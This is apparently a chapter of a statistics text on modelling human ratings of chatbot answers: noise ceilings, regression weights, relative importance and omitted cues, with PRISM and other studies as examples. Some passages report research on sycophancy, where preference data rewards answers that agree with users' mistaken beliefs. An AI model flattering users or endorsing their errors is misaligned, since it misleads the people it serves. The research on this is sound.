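The noise ceiling is the best agreement any model could reach, given the reviewer's inconsistency. To estimate it for ratings, one assumes that each rating is a stable opinion plus a random error, and that errors on different days are unrelated. The correlation between the reviewer's ratings of the same outputs on two different days, called the reliability, is then the share of the variance in ratings that comes from stable opinions. A perfect model would predict the stable opinions exactly, so its $R^2$ would equal the reliability and its correlation with the ratings would be the square root of the reliability.

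Dividing the surrogate's correlation by that maximum gives an estimate of how well it predicts the stable opinions:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

Hoffman had his two judges of intelligence rate the same 100 profiles again after several days. Their reliabilities were .876 and .836. For the first judge, .948 divided by the square root of .876 is 1.01, which Hoffman reported as "1.00+". For the second, .829 divided by the square root of .836 is .907. Squaring .907 gives 82.3%, which leaves 17.7% of the variance in this judge's stable opinions unexplained. Hoffman concluded that a weighted sum was quite sufficient for the first judge and less appropriate for the second.

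No true correlation exceeds 1, so the first result may reflect sampling error. With 100 profiles, the 95% interval for a reliability of .876 runs from about .82 to .91, which puts the corrected correlation between .99 and 1.05. The judge may also have weighted the cues a little differently in the two sessions. A regression fitted to one session can capture that session's weights, but the shift lowers the correlation between sessions just as noise would, so the estimated ceiling is too low.

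The second judge's reliability is similarly uncertain. It could plausibly be anything from .77 to .89, which would leave 10% to 22% unexplained. So the gap is probably real, but 17.7% is only a rough estimate of its size. In Hoffman's experiment, the judges saw only nine numbers per person, and the regression had all nine, so the gap had to come from how the second judge combined them. With chatbot answers, a gap could equally come from something in the prose that nobody measured.

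Not all disagreement between sessions is random. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and let them revise their ratings of conversations with chatbots. Some changed a rating after running the code or cooking the recipe the chatbot gave them. A long gap between ratings helps people forget their first score, but it also gives them time to find out whether the advice was good. These revisions shouldn't count as noise if the surrogate is meant to predict first impressions. The analyst can reduce the problem by repeating answers that reviewers are unlikely to act on, or by asking reviewers what changed their minds.

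### The noise ceiling for choices

Suppose a reviewer chooses between two answers in each of many pairs. When he sees the pairs again, he makes the same choice 80% of the time. A perfect model would agree with him at least 80% of the time, and may agree more often.

Suppose a reviewer has a firm preference in 60% of the pairs and tosses a coin in the other 40%. If he judged the same pairs again, he would repeat all his firm choices and, on average, half his coin tosses, so he would agree with himself 80% of the time. A perfect model would also predict all the firm choices and half the tosses, so in this case the reviewer's agreement with himself would be the right upper limit for the model's expected accuracy.

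Now suppose that he has a preference in every pair but makes mistakes at a constant rate. He picks the answer he prefers with probability $p$. He repeats himself if he picks it both times or misses it both times, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2 = 0.8$$

which gives $p = 0.887$. A perfect model always predicts the answer he prefers, and it is right 88.7% of the time. It agrees with him more often than he agrees with himself because only his side of the comparison contains mistakes. When he is compared with himself, both sides do. Every other mixture of firm and shaky preferences gives a ceiling between these two. In general, if he repeats a share $a$ of his choices,

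$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Showing each pair a third time doesn't narrow the range, because he would make the same choice all three times in 70% of pairs whether he tosses coins or errs at a constant rate. Showing each pair four times does narrow it, because he would split two against two in 15% of pairs if he tosses coins and in 6% if he errs at a constant rate.

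In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They stuck with their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", but only 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their surrogate, a logistic regression on twelve cues, only on the 291 pairs with a clear preference. It predicted 72.8% of the choices of held-out people, which the researchers described as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%.

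However, the formula allows a ceiling as high as 84.6% for a repeat rate of 73.9%, though it is only approximate here because participants could also call two answers "about the same". Always choosing the answer written without stored facts would have been right 55.0% of the time. The surrogate covers 94% of the distance from that rule's accuracy to the ceiling if the ceiling is 73.9%, and 60% if it is 84.6%. The repeat rate comes from just 46 pairs, so its 95% interval is roughly 60% to 84%. These data can't show whether better cues would help a lot or hardly at all.

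### Ceilings from several reviewers

Few studies of AI outputs ask a reviewer to judge the same output twice. More often, several reviewers each judge it once, and researchers estimate a ceiling from how much the reviewers disagree, a calculation that is easy to get wrong.

In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, five raters chose between the designs in each pair. The proposed ceiling is the average share of raters who sided with the majority, 0.741. No model that gives one answer per pair can match the individual votes more often than that, but it could match the majority vote more often, since each pair has only one majority answer. The number also overestimates how often a new rater would agree with the majority. *TASTE* describes the ceiling as one rater's agreement with the other four, but its formula counts each rater's own vote in the majority. Because five votes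 can never split evenly, five people tossing coins would get 0.69 by this formula, which is not far below 0.741.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting each text's annotators into two groups. The researchers estimate the best possible prediction from one group, then score both that prediction and the model against the other group. Coin-tossers would now get 50%, as they should. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the researchers take it as a sign that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that they scored the model and the ceiling differently, and not as evidence that the model is superhuman.

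Another common method compares each person's ratings with the group's average. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses the typical correlation between the two as an upper bound for models, but warns that models may exceed it. They may well do so legitimately, because one person's ratings contain errors that a model predicting the average doesn't need to reproduce. The typical correlation is still a useful benchmark for replacing one reviewer.

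Researchers can also adjust for the disagreement, as Hoffman did for ratings. In *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel plans, two annotators gave the same one of three possible labels 71.7% of the time. If everyone errs at the same rate on every item, each annotator matches the true label 83.9% of the time, and a model that agrees with the annotators 60.3% of the time matches the true label 68.9% of the time. Having three labels makes this assumption testable. It implies that three annotators should all agree on about 59% of items, as they did. If some items had been obvious and the rest pure guesswork, the figure would have been about 62%.

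*TripScore* could treat disagreement as error because it assumed that each item had a true label. But two people who disagree about which of two poems is better may each be consistent in their own judgments. Disagreement between people therefore limits how accurate a pooled model can be, because it must make the same prediction for everyone, whereas the highest accuracy a model of one person can reach depends only on how consistent that person is.

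### The PRISM test

Chen and colleagues put a simple surrogate through most of these tests in their study of PRISM. The participants wrote their own prompts in up to seven conversations each. Some were free to discuss anything, and others had to discuss their values or a controversial topic. The models dated from late 2023. Participants rated each answer to their opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings often differed widely within a conversation, with a median gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers.

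The regression is

$$s_{icj} = \alpha_c + \sum_{k=1}^{12}\beta_k x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{icj}$$

where $s_{icj}$ is the rating that participant $i$ gave answer $j$ in conversation $c$. The constant $\alpha_c$ absorbs whatever the answers in a conversation have in common, such as a difficult prompt or a generous rater. The $x$'s are the twelve cues and the $\beta$'s their captured weights. The next two terms adjust for the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen, and $\varepsilon_{icj}$ is the error. Before fitting, Chen and colleagues subtracted each conversation's average from every cue, then divided by the standard deviation of what was left. A weight is therefore the number of rating points that go with one standard deviation of difference between answers to the same prompt.

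| Cue | How the researchers measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | Phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | List, heading and bold lines | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | 1.58 |
| Personal similarity | Similarity in meaning to the participant's self-description | 0.83 |
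| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.65 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a rule-based program | 0.19 |
| Validation | Praise such as "great question" | 0.09 |
| Lexical diversity | Variety of the vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Caution markers | Phrases such as "consult a" and "be careful" | 0.05 |

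The standard errors of the five largest weights are between 0.19 and 0.31, so none of the five is likely to be due to chance. The weight on length, however, was estimated from short texts. The models in PRISM were told to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57. Going from 40 words to 80 may please people more than going from 400 to 800, even though both increase the logarithm of length by the same amount.

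The full equation has an $R^2$ of 0.256 within conversations. Chen and colleagues calculated it on the same ratings they used to fit the weights, but this hardly matters, because about 35 coefficients fitted to noise would explain only about 0.2% of the variance in a dataset of this size. A bigger concern is that the text cues add only about six percentage points to what the author model and the screen position already explain. The five cues that the participants' opening survey had not asked about, including length, contributed at least as much as the other seven. Entering the cues after the author model can understate their contribution, because models differ in how long and how relevant their answers are, and any variance the cues share with the identity of the model is credited to the model.

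The researchers tested prediction on the 1,307 participants who had at least four conversations and at least one pair of answers with different ratings. They divided these participants into ten groups and predicted each group's judgments using weights fitted to the other nine, then repeated this with two more random divisions. They replaced the personal similarity cue with similarity to texts by the training participants, so that the surrogate had no information about the person whose judgments it predicted. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, close to the 66.9% that the bell-curve formula gives for an $R^2$ of 0.256. Fitting a logistic regression to the order of each pair, with the same inputs, raised pairwise accuracy by 0.35 points and top-choice accuracy by 1.11 points. A more flexible model raised pairwise accuracy by 1.11 points over the original.

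Participants wrote their own prompts, so holding out people also held out their prompts, but not the models. The surrogate was trained on an average of more than a thousand ratings per model, while a new model would have no ratings to train on.

Later turns in the conversations show how well the cues predict preferences without that help. After the first turn, participants continued with their favourite model and rated two answers from it at a time. The weights from the first turn predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs, where guessing gives 50%. These pairs are hard to predict because two answers from one model to the same prompt are often nearly alike, and people's choices between them may be close to random. Even so, anyone using these text cues to compare drafts from a single model should expect accuracy nearer 55% than 66%.

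None of these accuracies can be compared with a proper ceiling, because PRISM did not ask people to rate the same answers again later. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which introduced the data, lists 44 accidental repeats in which one participant rated identical answers to the same prompt, usually because two models from the same family had written the same thing. The answers appeared in the same conversation, so differences between their scores partly reflect how precisely people can place a slider. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored identical answers differently, by 15 to 90 points. The researchers had searched for differences of at least 15 points, so these cases show that large differences occur, but not how common they are.

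The nearest substitute comes from Kirk and colleagues, whose returning participants both rated and ranked four conversations in the same trial. The top-rated conversation was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, and the average Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.57. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so about 78.5% of pairs matched, ignoring ties. If the original PRISM ratings were equally consistent, the ceiling would lie between 78.5% and 87.7%. An accuracy of 65.8% would then be 42% to 55% of the way from guessing to that ceiling.

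But these participants judged the same conversations twice within minutes, when they could easily remember their first answers. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* waited three days and repeated 68.0% of their choices. With that repeat rate, the ceiling would be between 68% and 80%, and the PRISM surrogate would have covered 53% to 88% of the distance. Both estimates of the ceiling assume a model that knows each person's tastes. The PRISM surrogate applies one set of weights to everyone, so its ceiling is lower, and it may be closer to that ceiling than these percentages suggest.

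## Whether the fitted weights are the reviewers' weights

A surrogate can reach the noise ceiling and still have the wrong weights, because quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same predictions.

### Opposite priorities, similar scores

Suppose two perfectly consistent reviewers score answers by accuracy, length and tone. The first gives these cues weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the second gives them weights of 1, 2 and 3. Each cue has a standard deviation of 1, and each pair of cues correlates at 0.5.

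The covariance of their scores is the sum of the products of their weights on the same cue, plus 0.5 times the products of his weight on one cue and her weight on a different one:

$$(3\times1+2\times2+1\times3)+0.5\times26 = 23$$

By the same method, the variance of each reviewer's scores is 14 + 0.5 × 22 = 25. Their scores therefore correlate at 23/25, or .92. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two reviewers put 87% of pairs in the same order. A formula that weights all three cues equally correlates at .98 with each reviewer.

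These figures depend heavily on how the cues correlate:

| Correlation between each pair of cues | Weights 3, 2, 1 against 1, 1, 1 | Weights 3, 2, 1 against 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | .87 | .50 |
| 0 | .93 | .71 |
| 0.5 | .98 | .92 |
| 0.8 | .99 | .97 |

Real reviewers are inconsistent, which makes the differences harder to see. Suppose the first reviewer has a reliability of 0.78 and the cues are correlated at 0.5. A surrogate with his true weights would order 84.5% of his pairs correctly. A surrogate with equal weights would get 83.3%, and one with his weights in reverse order would still get 80.2%. An analyst who saw only the last figure might think the reversed weights were a good fit.

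Prediction tolerates wrong weights because small errors in the weights cost very little. If a surrogate's standardized weights on two cues are off by $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the cues correlate at $\rho$, its squared error grows by

$$c_1^2+c_2^2+2\rho c_1c_2$$

as a share of the variance in the ratings. Suppose the weight on length is 0.2 too high and the weight on accuracy 0.2 too low. If length and accuracy are uncorrelated, the mistake costs 8% of the variance. If they correlate at 0.9, it costs only 0.8%, because longer answers are then nearly always more accurate ones and either cue can do the other's work. If they correlate at −0.5, it costs 12%.

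Negative correlations between attributes therefore help an analyst learn the weights. The analyst can create them by choosing pairs in which one answer is longer and the other more accurate, so that reviewers with different priorities will often choose differently. The technical report *Equal Versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions: There Are No Free Lunches* examined the damage that incorrect weights do when attributes are negatively correlated.

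Regression can still find the right weights. With enough judgments, it will distinguish weights of 3, 2, 1 from weights of 1, 2, 3 even when the cues correlate at 0.5. But the evidence for the weights is then their small standard errors, not the surrogate's high agreement with the reviewer.

### Dawes and equal weights

The best-known demonstration that weights can matter little for prediction is in the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes predicted how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology, using each student's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their college. Predictions from regression weights estimated on half the students correlated .38 with the faculty ratings of the other half. An equally weighted sum of the three standardized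 cues correlated .48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only .19 with the later faculty ratings.

The committee's figure is weak evidence on its own because it rests on 23 of the 111 students. Its 95% interval runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes .48. But equal weights beat the human judges in all four of the other comparisons Dawes listed. Among students at Illinois, predictions made with equal weights correlated .60 with first-year grades, while the average judge's predictions correlated .33.

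These comparisons measure accuracy against a criterion, not agreement with the judges. Earlier research had found that a regression fitted to a judge's predictions was often more accurate than the judge. In 1971, several years before these comparisons, Dawes explained this by saying that the regression extracts the judge's sound principles and leaves out the effects of fatigue, headaches and boredom. If he was right, the captured weights should have contained some of the judge's expertise, which is why the comparisons bear on them.

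Dawes then had a research assistant build models with random weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) reported that these models predicted better on average than the models of the judges, and he wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." In the figures he published in 1979, the average random model beat the average model of a judge in three of five comparisons and lost in the other two. The widest gap was in the Oregon faculty ratings, where predictions from random weights correlated .39 with the ratings and predictions from weights fitted to the committee's judgments correlated .25.

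So if a surrogate turns out to be more accurate than the reviewers it was fitted to, an analyst can't conclude that it has captured how they weigh the cues. It may simply have the signs right. (Dawes was not quite ready in 1972 to give up the idea that a model distils a judge's expertise, but his results gave it little support.)

Weights are also not always interchangeable. In *A Criticism of Studies Comparing Item-Weighting Methods*, McCornack (1956) showed that two sets of weights can produce highly correlated scores and still differ in how well they predict a criterion. For example, if two surrogates' scores correlate at .92 and one surrogate's scores correlate at .50 with the true quality of the answers, the other's correlation with true quality can be anywhere from .12 to .80.

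### What correlated cues do to a weight

When cues are correlated, a fitted model can give weight to one the reviewer ignores, as in the example of the reviewer who rewards useful text and skips boilerplate. That example used correlations Hoffman took from a textbook: .400 between total length and the ratings, .000 between boilerplate and the ratings, and .707 between the two cues.

With two standardized cues, the weights are

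$$\beta_1=\frac{r_1-r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}, \qquad \beta_2=\frac{r_2-r_1r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each cue's correlation with the ratings and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the cues. Here $1-r_{12}^2$ is 0.5. The weight on total length is therefore .400/0.5, or .800, and the weight on boilerplate is −(.400 × .707)/0.5, or −.566. Statisticians call boilerplate a suppressor, because it removes from total length the part that has nothing to do with the ratings.

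The boilerplate weight of −.566 is strictly correct. It describes what happens when boilerplate increases and total length stays the same, which is only possible if useful text disappears, and the reviewer does mind that. If someone adds a disclaimer to an answer, boilerplate and total length both rise. Total length has a standard deviation 1.414 times that of boilerplate in this example, so its weight per word is proportional to .800/1.414, or .566, which cancels the −.566 for boilerplate. The regression therefore correctly predicts that the disclaimer makes no difference.

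Before interpreting a cue's weight, the analyst should ask what edit to an answer would change that cue and no other cue in the regression. If she can't describe one, she should work out the combined effect of a realistic edit. Whether an edit changes only one cue depends on which cues she included, and a cue she left out can distort the weights on those she kept.

### Dividing the credit among cues

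Hoffman addressed the difficulty differently, by looking for each cue's share of the variance the regression explained. He disliked ordinary standardized weights partly because they didn't add up to that variance, and partly because they couldn't be compared between judges whose ratings were not equally predictable.

Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions. The variance of the predictions is therefore equal to their covariance with the ratings, which is a sum with one term for each cue:

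$$R^2=\beta_1r_1+\beta_2r_2+\dots+\beta_kr_k$$

Dividing both sides by $R^2$ gives terms that add up to 1, and Hoffman called each of them a relative weight:

$$w_i=\frac{\beta_ir_i}{R^2}$$

In the boilerplate example, $R^2$ is .800 × .400, or .320, so the relative weight is .320/.320 = 1.000 for total length and .000 for boilerplate. Hoffman also considered someone who judges intelligence from high school marks and ignores the father's IQ, which correlates with the marks. If the father's IQ correlates with the judgments only through the marks, its relative weight is correctly zero.

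Most statisticians who have studied Hoffman's measure reject it, mainly because it can give a cue a negative share of the explained variance, which is hard to interpret. Suppose two cues correlate .6 and .2 with the ratings and .6 with each other. Their weights are .75 and −.25, and $R^2$ is .40. Hoffman's formula then gives the first cue 112.5% of the explained variance and the second −12.5%.

Dominance analysis, a later method, avoids negative shares. It fits the regression with every possible subset of the cues and records how much $R^2$ rises when each cue is added. A cue's overall score is the average of these increases, taken first within each size of subset and then across sizes. This average is also the cue's Shapley value, which comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. With two cues, the first one's share of $R^2$ is

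$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[r_1^2+(R^2-r_2^2)\right]$$

which averages what it explains alone and what it adds to the other cue. *A Monte Carlo comparison of relative importance methodologies* tested dominance analysis on simulated data against four older measures. One of them was the product of weight and correlation that Hoffman used. Dominance analysis came out ahead.

But it fails the tests that Hoffman set for his own measure:

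| Case | Standardized weights | Hoffman's relative weights | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate suppresses part of total length | .80, −.57 | 100%, 0% | 75%, 25% |
| Cues correlate .6 and .2 with the ratings and .6 with each other | .75, −.25 | 112.5%, −12.5% | 90%, 10% |
| Reviewer ignores the second cue, which correlates .707 with the first | .60, 0 | 100%, 0% | 75%, 25% |

In the last row, the first cue correlates .60 with the reviewer's ratings. He pays no attention to the second cue, and the regression correctly gives it a weight of zero. The second cue's Shapley share is still 25%, because it predicts the ratings fairly well when the first cue is left out of the regression. That share is a reasonable measure of how useful the cue is for prediction, but it would be a poor description of how the reviewer makes his ratings.

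All of these methods give the same shares when the cues are uncorrelated. When the cues are correlated, the analyst can use Shapley shares to decide which ones a predictive model needs. But to learn what influences the reviewer, she should go back to the weights and consider what each would mean for an actual edit.

### Units and range

Standardizing the cues removes their units, and Dawes called it nonsensical to add unlike quantities without doing so first. But standardizing also makes each weight depend on how much its cue varies in a particular set of cases.

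He compared an applicant with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Suppose exam scores have a standard deviation of 70, so the first applicant is one standard deviation ahead on the exam. In a pool where grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, the second applicant is two standard deviations ahead on grades and wins under equal weights. In a pool where grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, the second applicant is only 0.8 standard deviations ahead on grades, and the first wins. Equal weights therefore make the same difference in grades count for more in the first pool than in the second.

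Captured weights have the same problem, because they can change with the sample of answers even when the reviewer's judgment does not. Suppose a reviewer always gives 0.05 points for each extra word and one point for each extra percentage point of correct claims. One analyst shows him answers whose length has a standard deviation of 200 words and whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation raises his rating by 10 points for length and 4 points for accuracy, so length appears to matter more. Another analyst uses answers with standard deviations of 40 words and 15 percentage points. The same calculation now gives 2 points for length and 15 for accuracy, so accuracy appears to matter far more.

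The same caution applies to the weights from PRISM, because each one is the effect of a typical difference between answers in the same conversation. Length had a larger weight than relevance, but that order reflects how much the chatbots' answers varied in length and relevance as well as what people liked. If the answers came from newer models that all write at similar length, the same people's choices could produce a smaller weight for length.

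A trade-off rate transfers more easily from one set of answers to another. The imaginary reviewer will accept a loss of one percentage point of accuracy in return for 20 extra words, and both analysts would find this rate by dividing one raw weight by the other. Dawes pointed out in 1972 that random error in the ratings shrinks all the standardized weights by the same factor on average, which preserves their ratios. An analyst can compare a careful reviewer with an erratic one by their trade-off rates if she has enough judgments from the erratic one to estimate his rate.

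But the rate holds only within the range she showed. Someone who welcomes 20 more words in a 60-word answer may not welcome them in a 900-word answer.

### Reading weights from 15,000 preferences

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to interpret the weights behind chatbot preferences. They wanted to know whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, meaning answers that win approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 cues, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs, with a label of +1, 0 or −1 for each cue.

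They then predicted people's choices with a Bayesian logistic regression, which combines the data with a prior (a starting assumption about the weights) to produce a range of plausible values for each weight. Their prior was that a cue was equally likely to help or hurt an answer and that most weights were close to zero. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

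A single cue changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points when the other cues were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest cues, though being authoritative was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Being truthful also improved an answer's chance of winning.

Sharma and colleagues warned that their separate estimates for agreement with the user's stated views and agreement with the user's implied views might be unreliable. The two estimates had a correlation of −0.3, so versions of the regression that gave more weight to one tended to give less to the other. The researchers reported only the combined effect, which is the right choice when the data can't separate two cues.

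The researchers thought the other effects were stable because the estimates for those cues were only weakly correlated with each other, and the same broad pattern appeared when they left out a sixth of the data or dropped a cue from the regression. This is good evidence that the weights were not an accident of the sample, but it is less helpful if GPT-4 mislabelled a cue. The researchers argued that labelling errors were not a significant issue in such a large dataset, and labels from another model, Claude 2, gave similar results. But more data makes a weight more precise without removing the distortion from a badly measured cue. If both models tend to call well-written answers truthful, the weight on truthfulness will include some of the appeal of good writing whichever model's labels are used.

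The high accuracy also doesn't show that the fitted weights match the reviewers' weights. The researchers chose how strongly the prior should pull the weights towards zero by checking which setting best predicted held-out choices. Many sets of weights predict almost equally well, so this check does little to favour the correct ones.

The researchers also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions, in which they deliberately varied whether the answers agreed with the user. They prompted a language model to write both answers that corrected the misconception and persuasive ones that endorsed it. Crowd workers choosing between the two kinds tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The crowd workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so their choices measure how easily a persuasive falsehood can fool a reader, not how much people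 like to hear their own views.

### Three surrogates that predict equally well

The results in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) show how much surrogates that predict the same choices can differ in the influence they assign to each attribute. The subjects were language models, not people. They chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. For the drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

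Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression for each of eight model settings and each theme, using choices on 400 problems. They presented each problem in four ways, three times each way. On 100 new problems, the regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of choices. An attribute's contribution to a prediction is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The researchers called the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice the driver of that choice.

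They repeated the analysis with two more flexible surrogates. In one, a move from low to high could count for more or less than twice a one-level move. The other was essentially a table of how often the model had chosen each option for every combination of differences. All three surrogates predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of choices, too close to choose between them on accuracy. Yet any two gave different drivers in about 4% to 8% of cases overall, and the pair that differed most did so in 11% of the drug problems.

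Freedman and Toni present this as a sign of robustness, and for their purposes it is. But they had nearly ideal conditions, with four attributes, no prose, and subjects that could answer thousands of questions without tiring. Surrogates fitted to a few dozen ratings of chatbot answers, with correlated and badly measured cues, would probably disagree much more often.

The study also provides better evidence for the weights by testing whether changing an attribute changes the model's choice. In some settings, the researchers hid one attribute, or set it to medium for both options, and asked the model to choose again. They did this in 314 cases where the model named one attribute as the most important and the regression indicated another. Changing the attribute indicated by the regression altered the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The regression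 weights therefore reflected a real influence on the choices, and did so better than the model's explanations.

Better prediction did not bring a better ranking of the attributes in two of these tests. A surrogate for Qwen3-14B on the policy problems predicted 87.3% of choices but put two attributes in the wrong order when compared with the effects of setting each one to medium. A surrogate for Ministral-3-14B on the software problems predicted only 81.1% and got the whole order right. (The two misplaced attributes had nearly equal weights, so this was a minor mistake.)

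Equal weights did badly in this study, predicting 69.2% of choices correctly. The researchers had discarded every problem in which one option was at least as good as the other on all four attributes. The remaining problems were trade-offs, in which an advantage on one attribute usually came with a disadvantage on another, and weights matter most in such problems.

They also replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry. The regression identified packaging symmetry as the driver in only 1.6% of cases. An analyst of chatbot ratings can run the same check by adding a cue that no reviewer could care about, such as whether the answer has an even number of letters. If the regression gives that cue a substantial weight, the other weights are suspect too.

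### Trying the fit on known weights

Nobody knows human reviewers' true weights, so an analyst can't check the fitted weights against them. She can, however, simulate reviewers with known weights and test whether her method recovers those weights.

To test whether her regression can recover known weights, a researcher starts with the answers her reviewers judged and the cues she measured. She picks a set of weights, such as 3 for accuracy, 2 for length and 1 for tone, and uses them to calculate a score for every answer. She then adds random noise to the scores to create simulated ratings, with enough noise that the cues explain about as much of the variation in these ratings as in the real ones. She fits the same regression she used on the real ratings and compares the fitted weights with the ones she chose. Repeating this a thousand times with fresh noise shows how far the fitted weights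 typically are from the chosen ones, and whether they tend to err in one direction. If the reviewers chose between pairs of answers instead of rating them, she uses the logistic formula to turn each pair's difference in score into a probability, then draws the winner at random with that probability.

How this turns out depends mostly on the number of judgments and the correlations between the cues. The table gives the approximate share of runs in which the regression would wrongly put tone ahead of accuracy, calculated from the standard errors, if the cues explain 25% of the variance in the ratings:

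| Correlation between each pair of cues | 21 judgments | 50 judgments | 290 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 38% | 23% |

PRISM has roughly 21 judgments per person. With that many judgments and cues correlated at 0.5, the regression would reverse this reviewer's priorities in nearly a third of runs. At a correlation of 0.9, it would get them wrong in almost a quarter of runs even with 290 judgments.

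She should try several sets of weights, including one that contradicts her findings. If her regression on the real ratings gives length the largest weight, she can simulate reviewers who ignore length and count how often the regression still gives it a weight that large. If that happens in 200 runs out of 1,000, her finding is weak evidence that the real reviewers care about length.

The invented study has to include every step of the real one. If the researcher chose her cues by looking at the ratings, she must choose them again the same way in every run. If a language model scored some of the cues, she should calculate the invented ratings from the original scores, then add error to the scores before fitting the regression. She can have the model score the same answers twice and use the differences to estimate the minimum error to add. The true error may be larger, because mistakes the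 model makes both times won't show up as differences.

Simulating reviewers with known weights can show in an afternoon that a study is too small to recover anyone's weights, preferably before the real reviewers start. Recovering the simulated weights is weaker evidence that the study will recover real ones, because the simulated reviewers respond only to the cues the researcher measured and simply add them up.

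## What happens when the model leaves out something reviewers notice

A reviewer may react to a wrong date, a condescending phrase or a joke that falls flat, and no analyst measures everything that reviewers react to. An omitted cue is one that affects the reviewer's judgments but is missing from the model. Leaving out a cue lowers the model's agreement with the reviewer and can also distort the weights on the remaining cues.

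### How a missing cue changes a weight

Suppose a reviewer's ratings follow

$$y = 0.6A + 0.2L + e$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $L$ is length and $e$ is random noise. Both cues have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst has no time to check facts, so she measures only length. To work out what weight she will find, split accuracy into a part that length predicts and a remainder:

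$$A = \delta L + u$$

Here $\delta$ is the slope from a regression of accuracy on length, and $u$ is uncorrelated with length. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$y = (0.2 + 0.6\,\delta)\,L + (0.6u + e)$$

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with length, so a regression on length alone finds a weight of $0.2+0.6\delta$. The extra $0.6\delta$ is omitted-variable bias. It always equals the omitted cue's weight multiplied by its slope on the included cue. (If the regression contains other cues too, $\delta$ is the slope with those cues held fixed.)

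If accuracy and length correlate at 0.5, then $\delta$ is 0.5 and length gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Collecting more judgments won't correct the weight, which would still be 0.5 with a million of them.

For prediction, 0.5 is the best weight she could use, as long as new answers resemble the old ones. Longer answers tend to be more accurate, so a surrogate that uses only length should weight length more heavily than the reviewer does. But suppose a new chatbot pads the answers it is likely to get wrong, and the correlation between length and accuracy becomes −0.5. The reviewer's judgment hasn't changed, but the slope of his ratings on length is now 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. The surrogate still adds 0.5 for each standard deviation of length, so its weight has the wrong sign. If the noise has a variance of 0.48, the surrogate ordered 67% of the old pairs correctly but orders only 46% of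 the new ones correctly. A surrogate with the right weights on both cues would have ordered 76% of the old pairs and 71% of the new ones correctly.

Correlations of this kind can change sign between types of prompt. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, other language models scored 1,200 answers for sycophancy. Longer answers scored higher when the prompt appealed to authority (a correlation of 0.55), but slightly lower when the user was fishing for praise (−0.16), because the most flattering answers there were short and effusive. If reviewers respond to flattery and the analyst measures only length, the weight she estimates for length will depend on which prompts she used.

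Adding one missing cue can even move a weight further from its true value if another cue is still missing. Suppose the reviewer also dislikes padding, with a weight of −0.5, and padding correlates 0.6 with length and zero with accuracy. Accuracy and length correlate at 0.5 again. A regression on length alone now gives 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is correct only because the errors from the two missing cues happen to cancel. When the analyst adds accuracy, the weight on length drops to −0.2, because among equally accurate answers, the longer ones are longer mostly because of padding.

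### Choices are affected even by unrelated cues

If the model omits a cue that influences reviewers but is uncorrelated with the measured cues, the estimated weights on the measured cues stay unbiased when reviewers rate answers but shrink toward zero when reviewers choose between two answers.

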